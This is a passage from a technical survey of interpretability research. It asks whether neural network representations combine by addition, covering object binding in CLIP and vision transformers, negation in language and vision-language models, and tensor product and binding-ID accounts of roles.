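Averaging the representations of two objects, instead of adding them, could explain why single-object vectors do so much worse than vectors averaged over two-object scenes. It cannot explain why the two-object vectors also do worse when the objects share an attribute, because those vectors already have the right strength for pairs. In a two-dimensional map of CLIP's representations, Uselis and colleagues also found that two-object scenes lie near the line between the corresponding single-object scenes, where an average would be. They describe this as approximate addition. Addition and averaging are hard to tell apart in CLIP because its comparisons ignore vector length, and the sum and average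 of the same two vectors point in the same direction.

One could test this explanation by halving the strength of the single-object edits. Weaker edits often worked better when the objects shared an attribute, but this result also fits the previous section's explanation that part of the vector encodes only whether any red is present.

### How vision transformers keep objects apart

The patch vectors of a vision transformer can keep overlapping objects separate. Li and colleagues trained a quadratic probe to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. In DINOv2, the probe distinguished overlapping deer in a photograph and linked regions of the same deer that were not connected in the image.

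A linear probe did much worse at this task because it gives each patch a number and adds the two numbers. As the section on training explained, no such sum can determine whether two items belong to the same group. The quadratic probe multiplies activations from the two patches, much as a transformer does when it computes attention. The linear probe's poor result therefore does not mean that the network lacks the information.

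Li and colleagues also tested a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe increasingly separated the individual objects, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars together. In another test, with four identical cars, they compared matching patches, such as the same part of the door on two cars. For any two cars, the difference between the vectors of matching patches was similar whichever part of the car the patches showed. This would make "which car" an additive part of each patch's representation. However, the cars differed only in position, so the shared difference may just represent where each car was.

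Probes like these can also rely on easier cues, because patches that are close together or look alike usually belong to the same object. Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) removed both cues in *Objects as Addresses*. They compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs split between two objects of the same category in the same photograph, such as two zebras, and matched the pairs for the distance and direction between patches. Without this matching, distance alone would have ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 79% of the time.

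With matching, the similarity of the patch vectors ranked the pairs correctly only 55–63% of the time across eight vision transformers (guessing gives 50%). The best measures based on attention reached 62–81%. In each attention head, the network compares a patch's query with the keys of all patches to determine where that patch takes information from. The values, a third set of vectors, carry that information. Queries and keys distinguished individual animals better than values did, while values were better at distinguishing categories. All three are linear functions of the same patch vector, so that vector must contain the information that distinguishes individual animals, even though its overall similarity to other vectors barely reflects it.

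In the attention heads that best separated objects, patches from the same object tended to take information from the same region of the image, which Sabri and colleagues call their attention address. A person's head and torso usually had nearby addresses even though they look different. Identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses, and moving one copy moved only its address. These attention heads were in layer 10 of 12 in a DINOv2 model, so information about individual objects can survive in particular heads near the top of a network. Li and colleagues' probe no longer found this information near the top of a larger DINOv2 model.

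The researchers then took a query from a patch on one person and replaced the part that selects a location with the same part of a query from a patch on another person. The head's attention moved towards the second person, and the predicted movement explained 82% of the variation in the actual movement. Attention in later heads still favoured the first person, so the edit redirected one head without changing which person the rest of the network assigned the patch to.

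Grouping patches by this part of their queries also separated objects of the same category much better than grouping them by their final vectors (0.615 versus 0.289, where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance). A sum computed from the final vectors could therefore miss much of the information about which patches belong together.

These experiments mostly tested whether a network separates similar objects, not whether it handles occlusion. Sabri and colleagues ignored pixels where the labels of two objects overlapped, and assigned a patch to an object only if the object filled at least 60% of the patch's remaining pixels. This often excluded patches on the boundary between two animals, where occlusion has the most effect. A method that separates objects by location may also work less well when one object is directly behind another, since both then occupy the same region of the image.

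## Is "not X" the vector for X plus a vector for "not"?

Adding an object to a picture leaves most of the picture unchanged, even if the new object hides part of another. But adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value, so "Madrid is in Spain" becomes false and "Madrid is in France" becomes true. Whether adding "not" makes a sentence true or false therefore depends on the rest of the sentence.

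Suppose we analyse such statements into two parts: whether the fact holds, and whether the sentence contains "not". A statement is true when exactly one of these applies, which logicians call an exclusive-or:

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Fact holds | true | false |
| Fact does not hold | false | true |

If the representations are exact sums of these parts, a linear readout gives every statement a score of c, plus a if the fact holds, plus b if the sentence contains "not". To separate true statements from false ones, the scores must be positive for the two true statements, c + a and c + b, and negative for the two false ones, c and c + a + b. But each pair adds up to 2c + a + b, which cannot be both positive and negative. The same contradiction prevented an additive readout from determining whether two items belong to the same group.

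So if a linear probe can read truth from statements with and without "not", the representation must contain an interaction term. For a probe w that scores true statements +1 and false ones −1, we can even calculate how that term scores:

w·I = (−1) − 1 − 1 + (−1) = −4

This limits linear readouts, but not the whole network. An exact sum can still contain both parts, and a later layer can multiply them. For example, the fact could be coded as 1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, and the statement as −1 if it contains "not" and 1 if it doesn't. The product is then 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A network could therefore add the parts in its early layers and compute their interaction later.

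A readout of an exact sum can also look better than it is. It can be right about three of the four kinds of statement, and if only one sentence in twenty contains "not", a probe that ignores the word is right 95% of the time. (How truth probes do on negated statements is a matter for the section on probes.)

### What a fixed "not" would do to an answer

A similar problem arises when a language model chooses the next word, because a nearly linear map turns the final representation into a score for each word. If "not" always added the same vector to that representation, it would change a given word's score by the same amount in every question.

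Adding a fixed vector for "not" could work surprisingly often. Suppose it gives a large boost to the score for "Paris". Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model answers "Paris", which is right for Spain and every other country except France. For France, "Paris" already has the highest score and also gets the largest boost, so the model still answers "Paris". The same problem arises whichever capital gets the largest boost, because that capital is the wrong answer for its own country. The only way to avoid this is to give the largest boost to something that is never the original answer, such as "Barcelona".

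A model can therefore answer most questions of this kind correctly just by adding vectors. The informative cases are those where the original answer is also the model's most likely replacement.

### Suppressing the answer or constructing its opposite

Earlier language models often seemed to ignore "not". In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured how often their top predictions were words like "painkiller". The smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, made the fewest such errors in its family. Errors rose sharply when the affirmative sentence came before the negated one, because the models tended to repeat it.

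Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied the internals of newer models. They wrote 162 questions in four formats each, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and paired each with an affirmative version. For each pair, they chose one correct answer to the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and one to the negated prompt, such as "dog". Six models with about 7 billion parameters scored the correct answer higher than the other answer for 92–97% of affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of negated ones.

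Random guessing would also give about 50%, but in 95–98% of pairs, inserting "not" moved the models' scores in the right direction, away from "frog" and towards "dog". Zhou and colleagues call this sensitivity. It counts a change of any size, so a model can be sensitive to "not" and still prefer "frog". High sensitivity also doesn't rule out a fixed "not" vector, which might favour common words like "dog" over rarer ones like "frog" in every prompt. Showing that the scores for the same two words move the opposite way for "not a mammal" would rule that out.

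Some of the errors come from attention heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with "amphibian" with or without "not" before it. When the researchers stopped these layers from bringing in information from other words, starting from whichever layer worked best for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%.

The study then compares two ways of handling "not" correctly. Under suppression, the model first raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under construction, it builds a vector for "not an amphibian" that raises the scores of other animals, such as mammals. Both require an interaction, because what the model subtracts under suppression or adds under construction depends on the word after "not".

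In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the first step in processing negation looks additive. Early attention layers carry information about "not" to the position of the word it negates, and by layer 4 a linear classifier at that position could detect almost perfectly whether the prompt contained "not". Zhou and colleagues think this position plausibly holds the vector for "amphibian" plus a vector for "not", but they point out that this sum cannot explain the model's answer.

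The next step occurs in the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama. Disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. The researchers also converted these layers' outputs directly into word scores. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

A language model labelled the ten most promoted words at each layer from 10 to 18. In over 80% of the examples, at least one promoted word in at least one layer was related to the meaning of the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In over 30%, the most suppressed words included some related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct the negated meaning and suppress the original concept, and that construction is more prominent.

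The two percentages are hard to compare because many more words are compatible with "not biodegradable" than are closely related to "biodegradable". The examples of valid evidence given to the labelling model even include "Remaining" for "not biodegradable". With about ninety words to choose from per example, some matches would occur by chance. The evidence from later layers is also limited. The researchers inspected about 20 prompts with sparse autoencoders and, for eight of them, found dictionary vectors that promoted suitable answers. One of these vectors promoted "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source.

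### A shift that most negated questions share

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on questions negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", such as "What is not the capital of India?" They took the original questions from six existing benchmarks, including two with images. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When models changed their answer, 87–98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city for the India question.

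Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models did better on this test. The repetition rate fell from 61% for the 4B version to 37% for the 27B version. The checks on the questions covered grammar and meaning but deliberately ignored whether anyone would naturally ask them. Some of the repetition may therefore come from models treating a question like "What is not the capital of India?" as a mistake and answering the question the user probably meant, rather than from a failure to process "not".

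The pattern of errors is close to what a fixed "not" vector would produce. For each type of question, each model tends to have one answer that it gives most often under negation. When that answer was also the original answer, models were more likely to repeat it in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

Yoon and colleagues compared each question's representation with and without "not" at the last position of the prompt, using only cases in which the model had found a suitable new answer. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the changes were very similar across questions, with an average cosine of 0.853 to their mean. On average, at least 73% of a change's squared length therefore lies along one shared direction. This is strong evidence for an additive component, but the rest of each change may still depend on the question.

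They then subtracted the mean change from the representations of negated questions. If "not" only added this shared direction, subtracting it should restore the original answer. In Gemma 3 12B, it did so in at most 48.6% of cases, at layer 25. The table gives the results at the layers they used to compare models. The last column shows how far the subtraction moved the score difference between the two answers back towards its value without "not".

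| Model | Original answer, no subtraction | Original answer, after subtraction | Score difference restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% |

The effect is much weaker outside the Gemma models. For Llama, this is partly because layer 24 is too late. In a separate test on factual questions, subtracting the change at layer 14, including while the model wrote its answer, restored 21% of the score difference. In a similar test on Qwen, subtracting the change at an earlier layer restored only 5%.

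The 48.6% figure could understate or overstate the share of negation that is additive. The subtraction changes only the last position of the prompt, so later layers can still use the "not" in the earlier words, which could make the figure too low. It could be too high because a shared vector can restore the original answer without carrying any information about which answer to avoid, since later layers may process it differently in each question.

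Yoon and colleagues tested this last possibility in Gemma 3 12B. Subtracting the shared change brought back the original answer on 57% of a set of factual questions. When they also set a few later attention heads and neurons to the values they normally have when the question contains "not", this fell to 17%. Most of the effect of the shared change therefore passes through these later components, which also receive information about the question.

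One attention head shows how a shared signal can have a different effect on each question. An attention head multiplies the information at each word by a weight and adds up the results. In successful cases, "not" reduced this head's weight on words like "Spain" from 36% to 9%. The change in its output is therefore

(0.09 − 0.36) × (the vector it reads from "Spain")

For a question about France, the same change in weight removes part of the vector for France instead. This product of "not" and the country is an interaction term. The head is only a small part of the mechanism, because restoring what it reads from the country moved the score difference by less than 1%. Restoring the full outputs of five heads moved it by 21%, 256 neurons by 25%, and both together by 35%.

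However, reducing a weight to zero is not enough to reverse an answer. Removing the information from "Spain" removes the support for Madrid but doesn't suppress it, so something else has to determine which capital the model gives. In Gemma 3 12B, some of the neurons promote particular answers of the right kind, and they tend to promote the same ones whatever the original answer was. This explains why the model finds a replacement so often, and why it fails when the answer these neurons promote most is the one it should avoid.

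Ordinary fine-tuning made this worse. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions, using answers to other questions of the same type as targets. The share of changed answers rose from 53% to 95% when the original answer was not the favourite, but fell from 34% to 19% when it was. The model had essentially learned the fixed boost to "Paris", since a single answer made up about 92% of the responses to a typical type of question on new questions from the benchmark used in training.

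Another training method exaggerated the change in scores that "not" already caused for each question, until a different answer scored highest. This raised the share of changed answers on the five benchmarks not used in training from 47% to 85%, and the answers remained varied. But when the favourite was the original answer, the share rose only from 34% to 40%.

### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies found that "not" first affects the words it applies to, and that the middle layers then carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, replacing what the last position receives directly from "not" changed the score difference by only 1.3%, compared with 22% for what it receives from words such as "the capital of".

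The two groups disagree about where the new answer comes from. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model computes a meaning for "not gas" and promotes "solid". According to Yoon and colleagues, it weakens the original answer and promotes the same default answer whatever the question excludes. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions they tested. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar options, so a network can learn a vector for it, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities, none an obvious choice.

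But default answers could also explain some of the evidence that models construct a meaning for "not X". If "America" is the model's default continent after "not", it should appear for "not in Europe" as well as "not in Asia", and perhaps even for "not in America". Comparing the promoted words across these prompts would separate the two explanations. For factual questions, the evidence for default answers is currently better, because it comes from models' errors as well as from the words their components promote.

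The studies also explain failures differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to late attention heads that promote the original answer, and Yoon and colleagues to corrections that are too weak to overcome that answer. Both explanations could describe the same problem. When the model repeated its answer, the head described above had reduced its weight on words like "Spain" only to 17%, compared with 9% when the model succeeded, so it still promoted the original answer too strongly.

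Neither explanation accounts for all the failures. Yoon and colleagues removed what five such heads read from these words in Gemma 3 12B and also doubled the effect of "not" on the 256 neurons. The model still repeated its answer in 58% of the cases that had failed before. When the question was asked without "not", they found no sign in any of four models that these heads retrieve the answer more strongly in the failed cases. Stronger retrieval was a possible explanation because models repeat answers more often when they are more confident in them. In Gemma 3 4B, the heads gave significantly less support to the original answer in the failed cases.

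### Why CLIP finds dogs when asked for "no dog"

A language model has many layers in which to compute the effect of "not". CLIP's text encoder has such layers too, but CLIP then compares the finished text vector with the image vector by a dot product, and no later layer can correct the result. If the vector for "no dog" were the sum of vectors for "dog" and "no", the score for an image would be

image·dog + image·no

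The second term is the same for "no dog" and "no cat". It can raise the scores of certain images, such as empty rooms, for every negated caption. But if a dog in the image lowers this term, it does so for "no cat" as well as "no dog".

In CLIP, the vector for "not X" behaves almost like the vector for X plus a vector for "not". Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found that CLIP ranks photographs in nearly the same order for "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X", an image without the object outscored one with it only 11% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Four versions of CLIP with extra training on negated captions, and one trained on captions with shuffled words, scored 9–19%. Given captions of the form "neither A nor B", CLIP never gave its highest average score to images containing neither object, for any pair of objects.

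Two papers argue that the geometry of CLIP makes this unavoidable. In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) try to prove that no single text vector can score all images without cats above all images with cats by a fixed margin. They show that one vector cannot be very similar to many unrelated images at once, so it cannot score every image without a cat well above zero. But the margin doesn't require this, because images with cats can score below zero. Reversing the sign of a vector that detects cats gives those images negative scores. When Alshehri and colleagues reversed the scores for "X" in this way, images without the object scored higher 89% of the time.

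Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues' method also produces a single vector. For "a dog but not a cat", it starts with the vector for the dog caption and subtracts a multiple of the vector for the cat caption if the two are similar. With this change, CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 29.9% of negated captions, up from 25.0% and about the same as for ordinary captions (29.8%).

Kang and colleagues list three conditions for negation, which they argue conflict with recognising objects. "No dog" must be less similar to "dog" than to any other text, an image of a dog must be less similar to "no dog" than to another text, and "no dog" and "no cat" must be more similar to each other than "dog" and "cat" are. For a simple set of objects, all three can hold together. Give each object its own vector at right angles to the others, use the same vector for its image and its caption, and let

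"no dog" = (n − dog) ÷ √2

where n is a fixed vector at right angles to all the objects. The cosine of "no dog" is then −0.71 with "dog", 0 with "cat" and 0.5 with "no cat". The fixed vector n makes negated captions resemble one another, and the minus sign reverses the ranking. Relative to "dog", the change contains both a part that all negated captions share and a part that depends on the object. A CLIP-like space could therefore represent simple negation, but not by adding a fixed vector alone.

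The actual text vector for "not X" is partly the vector for X plus a shared vector for "not". Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" and found similar differences across objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. When they ranked images by this difference alone, images without the object ranked above images with it 70% of the time. But the difference is only 0.31 times as long as a full text vector, so "X" and "not X" still have a cosine of about 0.95, and the object's own vector outweighs the difference in the dot product.

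The useful part of the difference is specific to each object. In a further test, the researchers removed from each negated caption's vector its component along the object's vector. What remained was again similar across objects and ranked the images correctly 65% of the time. But when they used one object's remainder to rank images for another, accuracy fell to 51%, which is chance. The remainder from "not a dog" indicates that the caption is negated, but is almost no help in identifying images without a cat. Strengthening each object's own remainder raised accuracy for "not X" from 12% to about 66%, but did not help for "neither A nor B", because the remainder favoured images that contained the objects.

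The captions' vectors have to differ in the right direction, so making them less similar is not enough. Consistent with this, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) found in *How and where does CLIP process negation?* that the similarity between a correct caption and its opposite hardly predicted how well CLIP told them apart. The correlation was −0.22 when the wrong caption contained the negation and 0.03 when the correct one did.

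A fixed vector can be more useful inside the text encoder, where later layers can still combine it with the object. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish 4,000 captions from negated versions of them. The probes were at least 99% accurate at layer 4, which is unsurprising because the negated captions contain words such as "no" and "without". The researchers then moved each negated query's representation slightly along the probe's direction at every layer. For short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", a model judged that 54.3% of the top-ranked images matched, up from 44.9% without the change.

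The strength of this edit appears to have been chosen using the same queries, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Larger edits made the results worse, as one would expect if the added vector only signals that the caption is negated. Later layers would still need to combine that signal with information about the objects, which too large an edit would obscure.

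## How can a sum represent who did what to whom?

Inserting "not" changes the meaning of a sentence by adding a word. Swapping two nouns changes it without adding anything. Suppose each word has one fixed vector v and a network adds the vectors up (ignoring "the"):

- the chef sees the actor: v(chef) + v(sees) + v(actor)
- the actor sees the chef: v(actor) + v(sees) + v(chef)

The two sums are equal, so this is the same problem as with the red cube and the blue sphere. Here, the missing information is each word's role in the sentence.

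Different vectors for "chef as subject" and "chef as object" would make the sums differ, but a network would have to learn the vector for each combination of concept and role separately. Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s, avoid this by computing the vector for "chef as subject" from one vector for "chef" and another for "subject".

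### Multiplying words by roles

In a tensor product representation, the word is the filler and its place in the sentence is the role. For a small example, let the fillers be chef = (2,1) and actor = (1,3), and the roles subject = (1,0) and object = (1,1). To bind a filler to a role, we take their outer product (written ⊗), which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. With a slash between the rows, "chef as subject" is

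chef ⊗ subject = [2×1 2×0 / 1×1 1×0] = [2 0 / 1 0]

The representation of a sentence is the sum of its outer products. We can leave out the verb, which adds the same product to both sentences.

| | Chef sees actor | Actor sees chef |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | [2 0 / 1 0] | [1 0 / 3 0] |
| Object | [1 1 / 3 3] | [2 2 / 1 1] |
| Sum | [3 1 / 4 3] | [3 2 / 4 1] |

The first column of both sums is (3,4), which is chef + actor, the bag of words. The second column encodes the order.

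Recovering a filler from the sum is called unbinding. It uses a vector whose dot product is 1 with the vector for the role we want and 0 with every other role vector. For the subject, this vector is (1,−1). Taking its dot product with each row of the first sum gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the subject is (2,1), the chef. The second sum gives (1,3), the actor. Such vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

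Subtracting the second sentence from the first leaves

(chef − actor) ⊗ (subject − object)

This is the interaction term on a grid with nouns along one side and roles along the other. It can't be zero, or the two sentences would have the same representation. So the representation is not additive over nouns and roles, but it is an exact sum over pairs such as "chef as subject". A tensor product representation is additive over these pairs and multiplicative over the noun and role within each pair, so researchers who choose different parts can disagree about whether a network is additive and both be right.

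The multiplication restricts what the pair vectors can be. With 77 nouns and two roles, there are 154 pairs, but their vectors are all determined by 79 vectors, one for each noun and one for each role.

Networks store lists of activations, not grids, so Zhang and McCoy allow any linear transformation to turn the grid into a list. For a given role, every step after the filler's vector is then linear. Binding "chef" to the subject role therefore amounts to multiplying its vector by a fixed matrix:

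h = A·chef + B·actor + C·sees + constant

where A, B and C are the matrices for subject, object and verb. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as a method of its own, matrix binding, and point out its resemblance to attention. An attention head multiplies whatever it copies from another word by a fixed matrix, so a network could arrive at this code without ever computing an outer product. The same matrices can also encode nested phrases. If M₁x + M₂y represents a phrase, then M₁(M₁x + M₂y) + M₂z represents a larger one that contains it.

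Their survey also covers schemes that compress the outer product, because two vectors of n numbers produce n² products. Other schemes in the survey bind lists of zeros and ones by shuffling one list and using it to flip entries of the other. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that all the major schemes of this kind are special cases of the linearly transformed tensor product. A good fit to a linearly transformed tensor product is therefore evidence that a network uses some scheme of this kind, but it doesn't show which one.

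### Does the code fit trained networks?

Zhang and McCoy began with recurrent networks, which read a list item by item and compress it into one vector. They trained small networks of three designs to copy or reverse lists of six numbers. The second half of each network had to write the answer from that vector alone, so the vector had to encode order. They fitted a tensor product representation to these vectors, with numbers as fillers and positions as roles, and gave the second half the fitted vectors in place of the real ones. The networks then produced the whole list correctly 99.97% of the time on average. The fit's R² averaged 0.94, but it was only 0.83 for one network whose output was still perfect. The part of that network's vectors that the sum missed did not affect the task, whereas in CLIP the missed part contained the binding.

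A network can also use a sum that a linear probe cannot decode reliably. In one of the reversing networks, a linear probe correctly identified the first number of the list only 59% of the time, yet the network's second half could reproduce almost every list from the fitted sum.

For language, Zhang and McCoy used 29,645 sentences like "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as roles. R² was 0.90–0.94 for three embedding models, which produce one vector per text. For three language models, it was 0.64–0.74 for the final-layer vector at the full stop, perhaps because training doesn't explicitly make that vector summarize the sentence. They report no comparable fit for a bag of words or an untrained network, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the variance depends on roles.

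They then derived other interpretability methods from the fitted code. Vector analogies follow by subtraction. If we replace "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject, all the other pairs cancel, and the representation changes by

W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

where W is the linear transformation. This change is the same whatever the verb and object are. In the embedding model ModernBERT, such changes had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another across sentences, and 0.94 with the change that the fitted code predicted.

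To find the subject, a linear probe can undo W as well as possible, unbind the subject role, and compare the result with each noun's vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single matrix, which needs no training on labelled examples. For the language model Qwen3-8B, probes built this way were 98–100% accurate, about the same as trained ones. In ModernBERT, the subject probe reached 90%, compared with 99% for a trained probe.

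Zhang and McCoy suggest that the probes for subject and object may rely on shared noun vectors, since the derivation uses the same ones for both. But the derivation would work even if "chef as subject" and "chef as object" had nothing in common. The sentences contain 82 different words and three roles, and the fitted code used at least 128 numbers for each word and four for each role, so W can map each of the 159 pairs to any vector. A good fit, accurate analogies and accurate probes are therefore evidence for a sum over pairs, but not for the multiplication inside each pair.

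Testing the multiplication requires noun-role pairs left out of the fit. Zhang and McCoy left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. R² for the embedding models averaged 0.95 on sentences with the missing pairs and 0.97 on other new sentences. These scores are encouraging, but 95% of the sentences with missing pairs contained only one of them, so much of the score could come from the verb and the other noun.

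McCoy and colleagues ran a stricter version, in which a decoder had to recover every word in its right place from the fitted vector. If a sentence contains n word-role pairs that are missing from the fit, and the network has no systematic way of combining words with roles, the decoder can do no better than guess which word goes where, with a 1 in n! chance of being right (one in six for three missing pairs). The fits clearly beat chance for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models tested, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. They did not clearly beat it for a small transformer trained to interleave letters or for GPT-OSS when it did arithmetic. This is the best evidence that networks combine words and roles by a rule. A similar search in CLIP for a rule that combines colours with shapes failed.

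The researchers also replaced GPT-OSS's own representations of the input, at every layer and word, with fitted ones. This lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on six tasks, including arithmetic, running short programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. They then tested 31 kinds of edit to the representations, and 90% of the edits succeeded. For example, subtracting "polite" as an adjective of the object and adding it back as an adjective of the subject made the model respond as if the sentence had contained "the polite economists" instead of "the polite tourists". Replacing a word usually required editing only the vectors at that word, but moving a word to another role also required editing the vectors at later words. The researchers had to specify the roles for each task by hand, so it isn't clear how to do this for ordinary text.

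These results seem to conflict with a long record of networks failing on new combinations. In one experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. But in their own tests, McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from the fit, not from the network's training. They suggest that training might arrange the vectors of familiar combinations in a regular pattern without enabling the network to produce the vectors of unfamiliar ones.

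Their example is word2vec, which keeps its word vectors in a lookup table. Suppose king − man + woman were exactly queen. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its vector would still be arbitrary, because the table does not compute it from the other three. It is an open question whether something similar happens in networks that compute their representations. If it does, a researcher could predict the right vector for "hedgehog as object" even though the network would not produce it.

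### Tags that link words

A tensor product packs a whole sentence into one vector. A language model also has a vector for each word, so it can instead mark which words belong together. Take the text "The chef lives in Lima. The actor lives in Oslo." On an account by Feng and Steinhardt that Wattenberg and Viégas summarise, words that belong together share a tag, or binding ID:

chef + t₁, Lima + t₁, actor + t₂, Oslo + t₂

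To answer where the chef lives, the model has to find the place with the same tag as "chef". Each word's vector can be an exact sum of its content and its tag, but the binding is the match between the tags in two vectors. Adding all four word vectors would destroy the binding, because Lima and Oslo could exchange tags without changing the total. Finding the match also requires multiplication, which attention can perform by taking dot products.

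The tags only have to differ from one another within a text, so they could be effectively random from one text to the next. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on many texts might then find no consistent direction for them.

More recent evidence suggests that the tags are more orderly. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that give several facts about each of several people. For example, Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" has person number 2 and relation number 2. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a linear regression could predict both numbers almost perfectly from two to five dimensions of the place's vector. Plotted in two dimensions, the places form a grid, with persons along one axis and relations along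 the other. The tag is therefore roughly the sum of a vector for the person number and a vector for the relation number. The regression favours finding a grid because it looks for directions that predict these numbers, but the results of editing the vectors also support a grid. Shifting the relation number by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer for the next relation. Disturbing random directions instead of the grid had little effect on accuracy.

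The grid's position in activation space depends on the subject matter. Dai and colleagues, who used only synthetic texts, found that a regression learned on one topic often transferred poorly to another, but transferred much better after they shifted the vectors. However, they calculated a separate shift for each cell, which guarantees that the cell averages match. Their tests with altered texts are better evidence that the grid is general. The grid remained when they removed some facts or reordered them, and R² stayed around 0.95 across 13 arrangements of persons and relations.

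Order can't be the whole explanation either. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports tests of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked for items near the beginning or end of a text but became unreliable in the middle. The models relied more there on two other signals, one that identifies the answer by the word it is paired with and one that points directly to the answer.

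### Relations as linear maps

Facts such as "the Colosseum is in Italy" also connect two things, but a network can learn them in training instead of reading them in the text. One proposal is that each such relation acts as a linear map, which computes the object's vector o from the subject's vector s:

o ≈ A·s + b

The matrix A and the vector b depend only on the relation. Vector analogies are the special case in which A leaves s unchanged. Adding a fixed vector cannot represent "opposite", but a matrix that reverses the sign of one coordinate can, because applying it twice restores the original. A matrix can also map many people to the same country by discarding the coordinates in which they differ, whereas adding a vector preserves their differences.

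*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) traces this idea to Paccanaro and Hinton in 2001 and finds that such maps work very well for relations between forms of a word. For factual relations, how well they work varies with the subject matter. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) scores linear maps by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a score of 1 would mean that the right answer always came first. At the best layer, the score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.56 for buildings and 0.44 for films. Maps from the input embeddings did considerably worse than those from later layers, so earlier layers seem to help make facts linearly readable.

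Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested whether a linear probe could predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from the sentence's representation alone. For questions about tense and truth, the probe's F1 scores (a measure of agreement with the model's answers, with a maximum of 1) were at least 0.90 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For the question of which language the sentence was in, the score was 0.98 for Llama but 0.62 for Gemma. An older method, which estimates the map from the network's derivatives at a few examples, missed several of these relations, so its failures are weak evidence that a relation is nonlinear. However, mapping musicians to their instruments would be considerably harder than these tasks, because the questions had between two and 20 possible answers and a property such as tense belongs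 to a single sentence.

Other evidence suggests that relation maps mostly read properties of the subject. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both extracted roughly "country of X". The maps worked on new relations only when these were close in meaning to the old ones.

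In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a relation's map would work, without using any information about the relation. They built one general readout for entities in Olmo-3-7B and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this rank correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation's own map worked. They also found flaws in the usual datasets. For example, many universities' names begin with the token "University", so a map can score well on these examples without identifying the institution.

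A relation map is thus often closer to a probe for something the subject's vector already contains. This fits the subject heads in factual recall, which promote "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" even when the question is about his country. It also means that these maps don't solve the problem of the chef and the actor. The network has to get who saw whom from the sentence, because its stored information about chefs doesn't include what happened to this one.

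### When role and position come apart

In sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the subject (the one who acts) is always the second word, so fits to these sentences can't distinguish a role for subjects from a role for second words. In a passive sentence such as "the chef will be seen by the actor", the second word is instead the one acted on.

McCoy and colleagues also fitted sentences with more varied structures, including passives and subordinate clauses. Roles that count a word's position from both ends of the sentence fitted the vector at the full stop much better than grammatical roles did. That vector seems mainly to record word order, so the network would still have to compute who did what. But when GPT-OSS had to turn active sentences into passive ones, grammatical roles fitted its word vectors better than positions did. Edits that respected the grammar worked, while edits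 based on position mostly failed. Whether a network has a role for "subject" may therefore depend on which vectors we examine and on the network's task.

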